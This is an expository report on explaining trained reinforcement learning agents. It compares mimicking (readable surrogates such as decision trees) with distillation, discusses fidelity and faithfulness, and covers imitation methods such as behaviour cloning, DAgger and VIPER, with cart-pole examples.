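# Mimicking and distillation: two ways to explain a trained reinforcement learning agent

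## What a trained agent contains and what can be explained about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in reward. Researchers have applied it to games, robotics and other tasks that require a long series of decisions. In the more capable systems, a neural network chooses the actions, and nobody can tell by looking at the network why it picks one over another. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain these choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field. For agents that have finished training, *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vouros, 2023) distinguishes mimicking, which trains a readable copy of the agent and explains the copy, from distillation, which works directly on the agent. Both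 start with a trained agent, and what that agent contains limits what anyone can explain about it.

### A cart, a pole and a policy

The cart-pole task is a common teaching example. A pole is hinged at its base to a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent has to keep the pole up by pushing the cart. In Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a software version of the task, the state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right. Every step earns a reward of 1, including the last. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

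A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Some policies fix one action per state, written $\pi(s) = a$; others give each action a probability, $\pi(a|s)$. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

An agent that balances the pole for all 500 steps gets an undiscounted return of 500. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a typical setting, its discounted return is about 99.3.

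The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,]$$

Suppose that at step 100 of an episode the pole is leaning right, close to the 12-degree limit. A push to the right would save it, and the policy would then balance it for the remaining 400 steps, while a push to the left would let it fall two steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the Q-value of "right" is about 98.2 and that of "left" is about 3.0.

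Only some trained agents estimate Q-values. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), another common training method, trains a network that outputs action probabilities directly. PPO also trains a second network to estimate how good each state is, but that network only helps with training and plays no part in choosing actions. Its estimates are therefore not the reason the agent chose a particular action.

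### Why a readable file is still a black box

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, used networks with two layers of 64 units. For cart-pole, which has four inputs and two outputs, such a network has 4,610 weights and biases. Anyone with the file can read them all and work out by hand what the agent will do in any state. But a reader can't get a statement such as "it pushes right when the pole is falling right" from the list, because no single weight stands for falling and every output depends on thousands of weights. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, explain that following each parameter and scaling that up to the whole network is intractable, so even experts do not know which features the network takes into account or how it handles them. In this sense, a network is a "black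 box" because people can't understand how it works, even if they can read every parameter.

Vouros draws a related line between inspecting a model and explaining it. Displaying a network's internal elements solves what he calls the model inspection problem, and it can leave the viewer with no grasp of the policy at all. He treats those elements as windows onto the agent from which an explainer still has to build something a person can use. Roughly in order of the access they demand, an explainer could have:

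- recorded trajectories, that is, logs of states, actions and rewards from past episodes;
- answers to new queries, where the explainer sets up a state (pole at 11 degrees, cart at rest) and notes the action, even if the agent would never get into that state by itself;
- Q-values, which show by how much one action beat another and so carry more than the bare choice;
- activations, the outputs of the hidden units as a particular state passes through the network;
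- the weights themselves, which stay the same from state to state once training has stopped.

Queries can reveal more about an agent than logs can. A log contains one action for each state visited and nothing about neighbouring states. With queries, the explainer can change one of the four cart-pole numbers, keep the others fixed, and see whether the push changes. Saulières calls a method model-agnostic if it treats the agent as a black box and relies on observed behaviour or on a surrogate (a readable model trained to copy the agent), and model-specific if it depends on the type of policy inside.

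### How a decision tree chooses

Decision trees are the most common surrogate in Saulières's survey, used in 17 of the 34 works he lists under surrogate models of a policy. Each internal node of a tree compares one feature of the state with a fixed threshold, and the result determines which of two branches to follow. Each leaf holds an action. A person can find the tree's action for a given state by following the branches from the top.

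Vos and Verwer show a cart-pole tree with four paths. If the pole leans left and is turning left, the tree pushes left, which swings the pole back to the right. If the pole leans right and is turning right, the tree pushes right. In the other two cases, the pole is already turning back toward upright, and the tree pushes toward the side the pole leans to. These four paths are the entire policy, and a tree with four leaves comes close to the best possible return on this task.

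Harder tasks need larger trees. In the swing-up variant, the pole starts out hanging below the cart, and Vos and Verwer needed between 64 and 128 leaves to approach the best return. They concede that even a 29-node tree for this task may be too large to interpret exactly, though its parts can still be understood. Its first comparisons are on cart position, and the branches for the far left and far right of the track mirror each other.

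Readability also depends on what the features mean. Vos and Verwer picked tasks with informative features and avoided image inputs, where each feature is one pixel. The human study in *ReShap* (2026) used a tree over numbered features, and its questions used values such as 6909.615 for Feature 2. A person can follow that tree to a leaf and still learn very little about why the action makes sense.

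Each node in a standard tree also tests only one feature, so the tree can divide the state space only along lines parallel to its axes. *CDT* (2020) gives a known hand-written solution to cart-pole: push right if $3\theta + \dot\theta > 0$, otherwise left, where $\theta$ is the pole's angle and $\dot\theta$ its angular velocity. An ordinary tree can only approximate that slanted boundary with a staircase of splits. CDT instead chains two trees, so that the first combines features for the second.

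### Readable from the start, or explained afterwards

A decision tree can itself be the agent. Vos and Verwer's Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO) starts with a single leaf that gives all actions equal probability. The program runs this tree in the environment for 10,000 steps, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and fits a new tree to probabilities shifted toward those actions. It keeps the new tree if the training objective improves, and repeats this cycle 1,500 times. The literature calls the result's readability "intrinsic" because the tree a person reads is the same tree that moves the cart. A post hoc explanation is made after training, for an agent that wasn't designed to be readable, and is separate from the network that chooses the actions.

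There would be little need for post hoc methods if agents could be made readable without losing performance. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which argues for developing readable policies, reported no general method for deep reinforcement learning that was both interpretable and well-performing. The later results of Vos and Verwer are mixed. With at most 16 leaves, DTPO averaged a return of 494 on cart-pole, against 493 for a PPO network. On swing-up it averaged 414, against 517 for PPO and 599 for a DQN, though the spread was wide, with only three training runs per method. On a pendulum task DTPO did far worse than either network. So the case for a readable agent is good for small problems, but for many others people will have a network and want it explained.

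### One action or the whole policy

A local explanation accounts for one action in one state. For example, at step 212 the agent pushed left because the pole was leaning left and falling. A global explanation describes the policy as a whole, as the four-path tree does. Saulières adds a target between the two, a particular sequence of interactions, which suits questions such as why an episode ended with the cart off the track. A global explanation also provides local ones, since anyone can follow a given state down the tree. Local explanations can't safely be generalized to the whole policy, because even a hundred of them from states where the pole is nearly upright don't show what the policy does when it leans 10 degrees.

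### Fidelity, return and faithfulness

When the explanation is a surrogate, the usual check is fidelity, the share of states in which the surrogate chooses the same action as the agent. Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ for the surrogate and $D$ for the distribution from which the tester draws states:

$$F_D(\hat\pi,\pi) = \Pr_{s \sim D}[\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(s_i) = \pi(s_i)]$$

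*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines its fidelity score this way, as a percentage of states. When actions are continuous, such as torques, exact agreement is too strict, so researchers measure how far apart the actions are instead. *ORCAID* (2026), for example, uses the mean squared error on test data.

Fidelity depends heavily on the state distribution $D$, so a fidelity figure reported without $D$ is close to meaningless. Suppose a surrogate matches the agent whenever the pole is within 3 degrees of upright and in half of the states beyond that. A good agent keeps the pole near upright, so perhaps 98% of the states in its own episodes are within 3 degrees, and the surrogate's fidelity on those episodes is 99%. If the pole's angle is instead drawn uniformly from the whole permitted range of 12 degrees either way, the same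 surrogate's fidelity is 62.5%. A surrogate that drives the cart itself encounters a third distribution, because its early mistakes lead to states that seldom occur in the agent's episodes.

High agreement can also be easy to achieve. *ReShap* leaves out one fidelity result for each of two Atari games because the agent's recorded episodes contained only one action. A surrogate that always predicted that action would score 100% on those episodes.

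Fidelity differs from return, and a surrogate can score high on one and low on the other. A surrogate with 99% fidelity over a 500-step episode disagrees with the agent about five times. Those disagreements may do no harm if the pole is near upright, but a single wrong push at 11 degrees can end the episode. Two policies can also both balance the pole and still disagree. When the pole leans right by 0.05 radians and is swinging back left at 0.5 radians per second, the hand-written rule in *CDT* pushes left, while the four-path tree, as Vos and Verwer read it, pushes right. In the SILVER study, the decision tree outperformed the PPO policy. This is a good result for a controller, but it means the tree is very likely an inexact copy that acts differently from the PPO policy in some states.

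*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), an inverted pendulum study, shows that an agreement plot can hide differences in how a tree and a network control a system. The tree's actions closely tracked the network's when both received the same recorded states. When controlling the pendulum, however, the network applied finely graded forces, while the tree switched rapidly between a few fixed levels. Outside reinforcement learning, Eshbaugh's *Faithful to What?* (2025) found surrogates that closely fitted a regression network but lost its predictive advantage over simpler models. Some did worse than linear models he trained directly on the data.

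An explanation is faithful if it names what produces the agent's choices. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when somebody has to act on it. Suppose that in the recorded cart-pole episodes the cart is nearly always moving toward the side on which the pole leans, because the agent keeps moving it back under the pole. A tree that splits on cart velocity could then have high fidelity on those episodes to a network that relies on pole angle, but it would give the wrong reason for the network's choices. Querying the agent again with a different cart velocity but the same pole angle would expose the error.

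*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot directly observe a model's decision process, so they assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. The terms are also used inconsistently. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define fidelity by how "faithful" an explanation is to the model's prediction, while Vouros requires a surrogate with fidelity to identify the important features as well as reproduce the responses. A tester can count how often a surrogate and a model make the same choices, but needs separate evidence to show that they make them for the same reasons.

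### Why classification is the easier case

An agent's actions affect the states it sees next. A push to the left changes the angle, the velocities and every state after that, whereas an image classifier's answer has no effect on which image comes next. Milani and colleagues note that many methods treat the state as an input and the action as a label, and borrow the tools that explain image classifiers. Explaining one push in isolation leaves out the later states it was meant to bring about.

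The reward makes the agent's actions even harder to explain. In cart-pole, each step earns 1 whichever way the agent pushes, so the immediate reward doesn't explain why it would prefer left or right. One push is better than the other only if it leads to more steps later. A push that tips the pole slightly the wrong way can be correct if the cart is nearing the end of its track. A list of the features that mattered at that moment would show that cart position counted, but not why. Qing and colleagues give an everyday example in which a navigation agent sends a driver on a detour that seems odd because the driver hasn't yet met the congestion it avoids.

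Vouros adds that people are often poor at explaining their own sequential skills. His example is the classroom exercise of describing how to tie a shoelace, which few people can do in words although almost anyone can demonstrate it. For such tasks, he argues, explaining a chain of reasoning about long-term reward may fail, and a system may have to include examples of its behaviour as part of the explanation.

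## How the two families are defined and where the line blurs

Vouros defines mimicking and distillation as two ways of training a readable model on answers supplied by the agent, which serves as an "oracle". He separates both from building an agent that is readable from the start. Mimicking and distillation differ in their "receptive field", his term for where the explainer collects information.

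In mimicking, the explainer records the agent's decisions, state transitions and rewards as the agent interacts with its environment. The explainer can also consult the values that the agent assigns to states and actions. It then trains a readable model on these samples, without using the agent's inner components. In distillation, as Vouros defines it, the explainer directly transforms elements of the agent's internal models into readable models. Besides the policy, these internal models may include a value estimate, a model of the reward and a model of how the environment changes.

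A DQN trained on cart-pole, with two hidden layers of 64 units, can be explained in either way. Mimicking could mean logging the states and the agent's pushes and fitting a decision tree to the log. Distillation, in Vouros's sense, could mean recording the outputs of the last 64 hidden units in every state, grouping the states in which those outputs are similar, and describing how the agent moves from group to group.

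Vouros concedes that the literature does not draw a clear line between mimicking and distillation, and his own definitions leave the place of Q-values unclear. He allows mimicking to consult Q-values, but he also lists them among the elements an explainer can see through the "windows" onto the agent's models, which distillation uses to get its material. In the cart-pole DQN, the layer immediately after the last 64 hidden units outputs the Q-values. A tree fitted to those values counts as mimicking, while a readable model built from numbers one layer earlier counts as distillation.

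He also says that both paradigms produce approximations of the agent's models. Distillation in his sense therefore still produces a second model that can be inaccurate, but it has the advantage of a closer view of the original.

### Seventeen "generic" methods and one distillation

In an appendix to the survey, Vouros sorts 32 entries by paradigm: 17 "generic", 10 "mimicking", 4 "interpretable box design" (the agent itself contains the readable model) and 1 "distillation". He concludes that distillation is underrepresented and calls for more of it.

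That conclusion depends a lot on the labels. Vouros doesn't define "generic", and according to his table, 11 of the 17 generic methods use Q-values, activations or weights. Some of these need a special kind of agent. Reward decomposition, for instance, needs one that learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward. But at least one generic entry fits his definition of distillation very well, because it builds a readable model from the network's internal elements. In *Graying the Black Box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor use a DQN's activations, together with hand-made state features and rewards, to group states and build a simplified model of how the agent moves between the groups, which they call a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP).

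The ten mimicking entries are a mixed group too. INTERPOLE models any decision-maker's behaviour from recorded trajectories, and its developers tested it on disease diagnosis and had nine clinicians judge the explanations. Two methods by Madumal and colleagues train their readable models while the agent is still learning, so they aren't post hoc. The table lists raw network weights as the input for LVIN, although mimicking is supposed to leave the inner components alone.

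### The lone distillation entry

Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew proposed the one method that Vouros labels distillation. A follow-up paper, *Explainable robotic systems* (2020), describes how it works. As the agent learns, it stores every state-action pair it passes through in a list, the "episodic memory". When the robot reaches its goal, the algorithm divides the number of transitions in the successful sequence, $T_s$, by the total number of transitions, $T_t$, to get a probability of success:

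$$P_s = \frac{T_s}{T_t}$$

Suppose the memory contains 40 moves east by a robot from one cell of a grid, and 30 of them were in runs that reached the goal. The explanation for going east would be that the move has a 75% chance of success.

Vouros reasons that this process distils knowledge about why the agent favours certain actions. Yet a list of past transitions is a record of interaction, which belongs to mimicking under his definitions. His table lists Q-values as the input, but mimicking may use Q-values too, so the input doesn't show which family the method belongs to. The method also doesn't turn any part of the agent into a readable model.

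Another problem with using the memory to explain a finished agent is that it covers the whole learning period, including failures from when the agent behaved differently. If the robot often went east and then got lost in its early runs, those runs lower the success figure even if the trained policy never gets lost. The method must also record every transition, which, as Vouros points out, limits it to small tasks with discrete states and actions.

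Researchers later found other ways to produce the same kind of explanation. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) compares the memory method with two alternatives. One learns the success probabilities in parallel with the agent, using a table or a function approximator. The other, called introspection, calculates them from the Q-values and needs no memory. *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* (2022) gives the reasoning for tasks that end in a single reward $R^T$. If the agent is $n$ steps from that reward, the Q-value is roughly $\gamma^n R^T$, so

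$$n \approx \log_{\gamma}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a final reward of 1, a Q-value of 0.53 means the agent is about six steps from the goal. The method then changes the base of the logarithm, halves the result and adds 1, so that the numbers look plausible as probabilities. The output is a rescaled distance to the goal and only loosely a probability. The estimate is also unreliable until the Q-values have converged.

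An explainer can get a "probability of success" from records, a second learner or the agent's own value estimates, so readers can't tell from the form of an explanation what access to the agent it required.

### An attention mask that neither mimics nor distils

In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) wanted to show which parts of an image a trained agent relies on. Earlier researchers had built attention mechanisms into the agent, but this changes its structure, so it doesn't work for an agent that is already trained. Shi and colleagues instead put a second network, SSINet, in front of the agent.

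SSINet produces a mask $m(s)$ that contains a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel of the image $s$. Multiplying the image by the mask pixel by pixel, written $m(s) \odot s$, darkens the parts with low numbers. The agent then receives the masked image. Shi and colleagues train SSINet to meet two requirements:

$$\pi(m(s)\odot s) \approx \pi(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lVert m(s)\rVert_1 \text{ as small as possible}$$

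The first requirement for SSINet's mask is that the agent should act on the masked image as it does on the original. A mask of all ones would meet this requirement perfectly without explaining anything, so the second requirement keeps the sum of the mask's values low. This makes SSINet hide whatever the agent doesn't need.

Shi and colleagues train SSINet on states and actions from the agent's own episodes, with no human labels. They freeze the first half of the network, which is the agent's own feature extractor, and train only the second half. They tested the method on Atari games and on Duckietown, a self-driving car simulator, with agents trained by PPO and two other algorithms.

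Vouros labels SSINet as mimicking in his table, but says in his text that it doesn't aim to produce a readable model that either mimics the policy or distils its knowledge. Both judgments have some basis. SSINet learns from samples of the agent's behaviour, as a mimic does, but it also borrows the agent's feature extractor, an inner component, which points to distillation. SSINet can't replace the policy, because it never chooses an action. It isn't readable either, since its second half is another neural network, and people look at the mask instead.

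### How "distillation" came to mean making a copy

The term "distillation" had a different meaning before Vouros gave it his own. By his account, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2014) as a way to compress a network by training a "student" network. Rusu and colleagues applied the idea to sequential decisions in *Policy Distillation* (2015). Their teacher supplied samples that each contained a sequence of observations and a vector of Q-values, so the student could learn from more than the chosen actions. The purpose was to compress the network, which still leaves it a black box.

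Other researchers kept the procedure but made the student readable. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), Frosst and Hinton trained a soft decision tree, a hybrid of a tree and a neural network. Two years later, Coppens and colleagues did the same for a PPO agent that played a Mario game, and they too put "distilling" in their title. Vouros classifies their method as mimicking despite the title, and notes that Coppens and colleagues also call it mimicking.

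Several surveys of explainable AI use "distillation" for this kind of copying. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) defines "model distillation" as developing a separate "white-box" model that learns to mimic a network's input-output behaviour. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) uses "model distillation", "model induction" and "student-teacher approach" as names for inferring a surrogate from inputs and outputs. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2021) uses "model distillation" as another name for "mimic learning", whereas Vouros contrasts mimicking with distillation.

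Recent work on reinforcement learning follows the common usage. In *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025) divide the state space into regions, fit a simple linear model in each, and call this knowledge distillation. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) uses the word the same way in its title. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) uses both the old meaning and the new one. Its subtitle includes the phrase "distillation of interpretable policies", while its review of related work describes policy distillation as combining the knowledge of one or more experts in a single, typically shallower, neural network.

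### A wider meaning, and how far the pair has spread

From here on, "distillation" alone means explaining an agent by working directly on its inputs, outputs or internal parts, whether or not the result is a readable model. This includes saliency maps and studies of activations. The definition is a working convention, wider than Vouros's and not used in any of the surveys above. This report adopts it because Vouros labels more than half of his entries "generic", a term that doesn't describe how a method works. "Policy distillation", always written in full, keeps its usual meaning of training a student on a teacher policy, and it counts as mimicking if the student is readable.

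Other surveys use different terms. Ras and colleagues call mimicking "model distillation" and put saliency maps in a separate category, "visualization methods". In Schwalbe and Finzel's glossary, the closest term to Vouros's "distillation" is "deep explanation". That term comes from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and refers to hybrid systems that bring out semantic concepts from what a network has learned.

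Saulières's survey, the most recent large one, does not use Vouros's pair of terms, and it is unclear how many other authors do. Saulières builds on 12 surveys, including Vouros's, and sorts methods by what they explain and how they explain it. His list of surrogate models of a policy includes at least five of the ten methods that Vouros calls mimicking. He also reports that researchers in the field don't agree on any taxonomy. Milani and colleagues, for example, sort methods into those that identify important features, those that explain through past experience or the components of the task, and those that describe long-term behaviour. None of these categories matches mimicking or distillation.

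### Access and product

Much of the confusion comes from treating two questions as one. The first is what the explainer can access, which may be records of past behaviour, answers to new queries, or internal parts such as activations and weights. Schwalbe and Finzel call a related property "portability", meaning whether a method needs the model's internals. The second is what the explainer produces. This may be a stand-in, which is a readable model that a person studies in place of the agent or part of it, or a description of the agent, such as a mask or a success rate.

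The answers to the two questions are largely independent, and methods exist for every combination. Two of the six methods in the table below, AI-Interpret and SARFA, are new here. AI-Interpret takes recorded demonstrations from an agent's policy, searches for a simple logical formula that reproduces most of them, and converts it into a flowchart that people can follow. SARFA, a saliency method, alters parts of the input and measures how specifically each change affects the Q-value of the chosen action. The table gives Vouros's labels in brackets.

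| What the explainer uses | Stand-in | Description of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Records of past behaviour | AI-Interpret (mimicking) | Episodic memory of Cruz and colleagues (distillation) |
| Answers to new queries | LIME (generic) | SARFA (generic) |
| Internal parts | SAMDP (generic) | SSINet (mimicking) |

The two methods that Vouros labels mimicking differ in both the access they need and what they produce. Under the wider convention, AI-Interpret and LIME are mimicking and the other four methods are distillation.

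The access a method requires limits who can use it. SSINet needs the agent's network, so an accident investigator who has only a vehicle's logs can't run it, and neither can a customer whose supplier keeps the network secret. How a method can fail depends on what it produces. AI-Interpret produces a flowchart that can recommend an action the agent would not take, which is the basis of the objection to surrogates. SSINet can't fail in that way because its mask only shows which parts of the screen the agent relied on, but people then have to work out for themselves why relying on those parts led the agent to move left.

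### LIME, a surrogate for one state

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is the hardest of the six to place. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it to explain single predictions by any classifier. It makes many altered versions of one input, asks the model for its output on each, and fits a small readable model to the answers, usually a linear one. Versions close to the original count for more. In a simplified form for a policy, where $p(s_i)$ is the probability that the agent pushes right in the altered state $s_i$, the fitting step is

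$$\min_{g}\ \sum_i w(s,s_i)\,\big[p(s_i)-g(s_i)\big]^2$$

Here $g$ is the linear model and $w$ is a weight that shrinks as $s_i$ gets further from the original state $s$. Suppose the fitted $g$ adds 0.09 to the probability of pushing right for every extra degree the pole leans to the right, and hardly changes with the cart's position. The user learns that the agent's choice in this state depended on the pole's angle and hardly at all on the cart's position.

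LIME is mimicking by the definitions used here, because it queries the agent, trains a readable model $g$ to copy the answers and explains the copy. Yang and colleagues also class it as mimic learning. But $g$ would be unsuitable for a task such as balancing a pole, because it copies the agent only around one state. An extension, SP-LIME, gives a broader picture by selecting a varied set of representative cases, though each case still has its own local model. LIME also shows the user a list of important features, which is the same kind of information that a saliency map shows. Vouros describes LIME mainly as a tool for model inspection and labels it generic.

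SHAP, a method closely related to LIME, shows how close the two families are. Like LIME, it assigns weights to features through a linear model that matches the original locally, and Vouros describes one version, Kernel SHAP, as a specific instance of LIME. In his example from reinforcement learning, researchers used Kernel SHAP to estimate how readings from road detectors affected the signals chosen by a traffic-light agent. Yang and colleagues put SHAP under explanation by features and LIME under mimic learning, and remark that the connection between them shows how one kind of explanation can turn into the other.

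The width of the neighbourhood controls that change. If $w$ gives equal weight to states from the whole state space, LIME becomes an ordinary linear surrogate of the policy. If $w$ counts only states very close to $s$, and the agent's output changes smoothly there, the coefficients of $g$ approach the slopes of the output with respect to each feature. A gradient-based saliency map displays those slopes.

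## How a surrogate is trained from an agent's behaviour

LIME collects its samples around one state. A surrogate for the whole policy needs samples from everywhere the agent operates, and the easiest source is the agent's own episodes. The simplest procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained agent in its environment for many episodes.
2. Store every state together with the action the agent took in it.
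3. Fit a readable model, such as a decision tree, that predicts the action from the state.
4. Test the model on pairs that played no part in the fitting, then let it control the environment in the agent's place and compare the two returns.

Training a policy purely on recorded choices is called behaviour cloning. The term comes from imitation learning, a field in which researchers train one policy to copy an existing one, called the expert.

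*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applies this method to neural policies for teams of five to seven simulated drones, which had to capture targets on a grid without colliding. Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes and fitted one tree per drone with CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm. CART starts with all the pairs in one group, tries the available features and thresholds, and picks the split that best separates the actions. It then repeats this within each new group until the tree reaches a depth limit. On 20,000 held-out pairs, the trees' actions matched the network's 97.9% of the time.

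The choice of features made a big difference. Trees trained on each drone's raw observation, a list of 14 numbers for position, velocity and nearby objects, reached only 78.2%. Farooq and Iqbal reached 97.9% with 50 features of their own design, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received from other drones. Some of that gain may come just from adding the messages, which the network already received. The trees were large, with about 1,800 internal nodes per drone at a depth of 15.

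A held-out test can overstate a surrogate's accuracy. Successive states in an episode are nearly identical, so a random split of the state-action pairs leaves most test states with a near copy in the training data. Holding out whole episodes avoids this, but only running the surrogate in the environment tests it in the states that its own mistakes lead to.

### Why plain copying goes wrong

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the agent in 99% of states. If disagreements were independent from step to step, the chance of a 200-step episode without any would be

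$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

With the drone trees' fidelity of 97.9%, about 1.4% of episodes would contain no disagreement. The actual share may be much higher, because disagreements tend to cluster in the difficult parts of the state space. Still, over a long episode, even a surrogate with an excellent fidelity score will probably disagree with the agent at least once.

Even a harmless departure can lead to trouble later. Suppose the cart-pole agent keeps the pole within 3 degrees of upright in all its recorded episodes, and the surrogate makes a wrong push that lets the pole reach 5 degrees, a state absent from the training data. The tree still gives an action, because every state falls into some leaf, but that action comes from examples with the pole nearly upright. A second wrong push is now more likely than the first was, and it takes the pole even further from the recorded states. Imitation-learning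 researchers call this compounding error. Milani and colleagues likewise warn that surrogates in general may not be robust in new states, because they are based only on the states in their examples.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let $T$ be the number of steps in an episode, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the surrogate's error rate in the states the agent visits. Then

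$$\text{extra cost of the surrogate} \le T^2\varepsilon$$

Roughly, the first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps, with an average probability of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too, for a total cost of up to $T$. With 200 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 400, which guarantees nothing because an episode's cost can't exceed 200 anyway. To guarantee an extra cost of at most 1, the error rate would have to be no more than 1 in 40,000.

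The bound isn't just pessimistic, because there are problems that come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts a sequence and each prediction depends on the one before. If the model errs with probability $\varepsilon$ when the previous output is correct, the expected number of mistakes once it has to rely on its own outputs is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

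For $T = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is about 76 mistakes, compared with the two expected from a test on correct previous outputs.

Later theory is kinder to plain copying. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses a version that minimises log loss, which means it tries to give each recorded action a high probability. For an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, it proves that

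$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $D_H^2$, the squared Hellinger distance, measures how far the copy's trajectories differ from the expert's, $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the episode doesn't appear in the bound. The right-hand side shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the bound can hold only if one of the candidates behaves exactly like the expert. A small tree can seldom match a neural network exactly, so the guarantee rarely applies to a readable surrogate.

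An experiment by Ross and colleagues shows that recording more episodes may not help either. A person steered a kart around a floating track in the game Super Tux Kart, and a linear model learned to predict the steering from the image. Extra laps of human driving did not reduce how often the model drove off the track. The laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from the model's mistakes.

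### DAgger and the surrogate's own states

Ross and colleagues' solution is to collect examples in the states that the surrogate gets itself into. They call the algorithm DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Applied to a surrogate, it works like this:

1. Run the agent, record its states and actions, and fit a first surrogate.
2. Let the surrogate control the environment, and record the states it reaches.
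3. Query the agent for the action it would take in each of those states, and add these pairs to the dataset.
4. Fit a new surrogate to the whole dataset and go back to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

In the cart-pole example, the first surrogate lets the pole tilt to 5 degrees. The agent supplies the correct push for that state, which gives the next tree an example to learn from. The surrogate's actions determine which states the episode reaches, but the agent provides every label.

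The error bound for this approach comes from swapping the two policies one step at a time. Imagine a hybrid that follows the surrogate for the first $t$ steps and the agent for the rest. Extending the surrogate's part by one step makes no difference if the two policies agree at that step. If they disagree, the cost rises by at most some amount $u$, the price of one wrong action when the agent takes over straight afterwards. Over all $T$ steps,

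$$\text{extra cost of the surrogate} \le uT\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the surrogate's own states. DAgger's guarantee has this form plus a constant, provided that the number of rounds is roughly proportional to $uT$. If the agent can recover from any single mistake at a cost of 1, a 200-step surrogate with an error rate of 0.5% has an extra cost of at most 1, leaving the constant aside. Plain copying needed an error rate 200 times lower for the same guarantee.

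However, the two error rates refer to different states, and DAgger's may well be higher, since a tree of the same size now has to cover recoveries as well as normal operation. Also, a wrong push at 11 degrees can lose every remaining step, so if the surrogate ever reaches such a state, $u$ is close to $T$ and the bound is back to $T^2\varepsilon$.

On the kart, DAgger collected one lap of new data per round. Its linear model almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after 15. Ross and colleagues also tried Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state. Under plain copying, Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped well before reaching them and the data therefore had no examples of getting free. DAgger's early models got stuck too, but DAgger then added those positions to the dataset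 with the planner's choice of action. The final models covered about 3,000 units of stages that were 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of readable surrogates. It covers roughly 40,000 students, including trees, linear models and small networks, trained to copy existing agents. Behaviour cloning did worse than DAgger on classic control tasks and on simulated robots. The surrogates almost always matched the agents on classic control but on average fell short on the robots and on Atari games. Those averages include students of all types and sizes, some of which may have been too small for the task. The Atari result is based on only about 400 students.

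### VIPER and its weight

DAgger treats every disagreement alike, though some cost far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use the agent's Q-values to tell them apart. They wanted trees small enough for a computer to check for safety, and found that DAgger's were much bigger than necessary. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives each state the weight

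$$w(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return the agent expects from state $s$ when it follows its own policy. The weight is thus the gap between the agent's choice and the worst action available.

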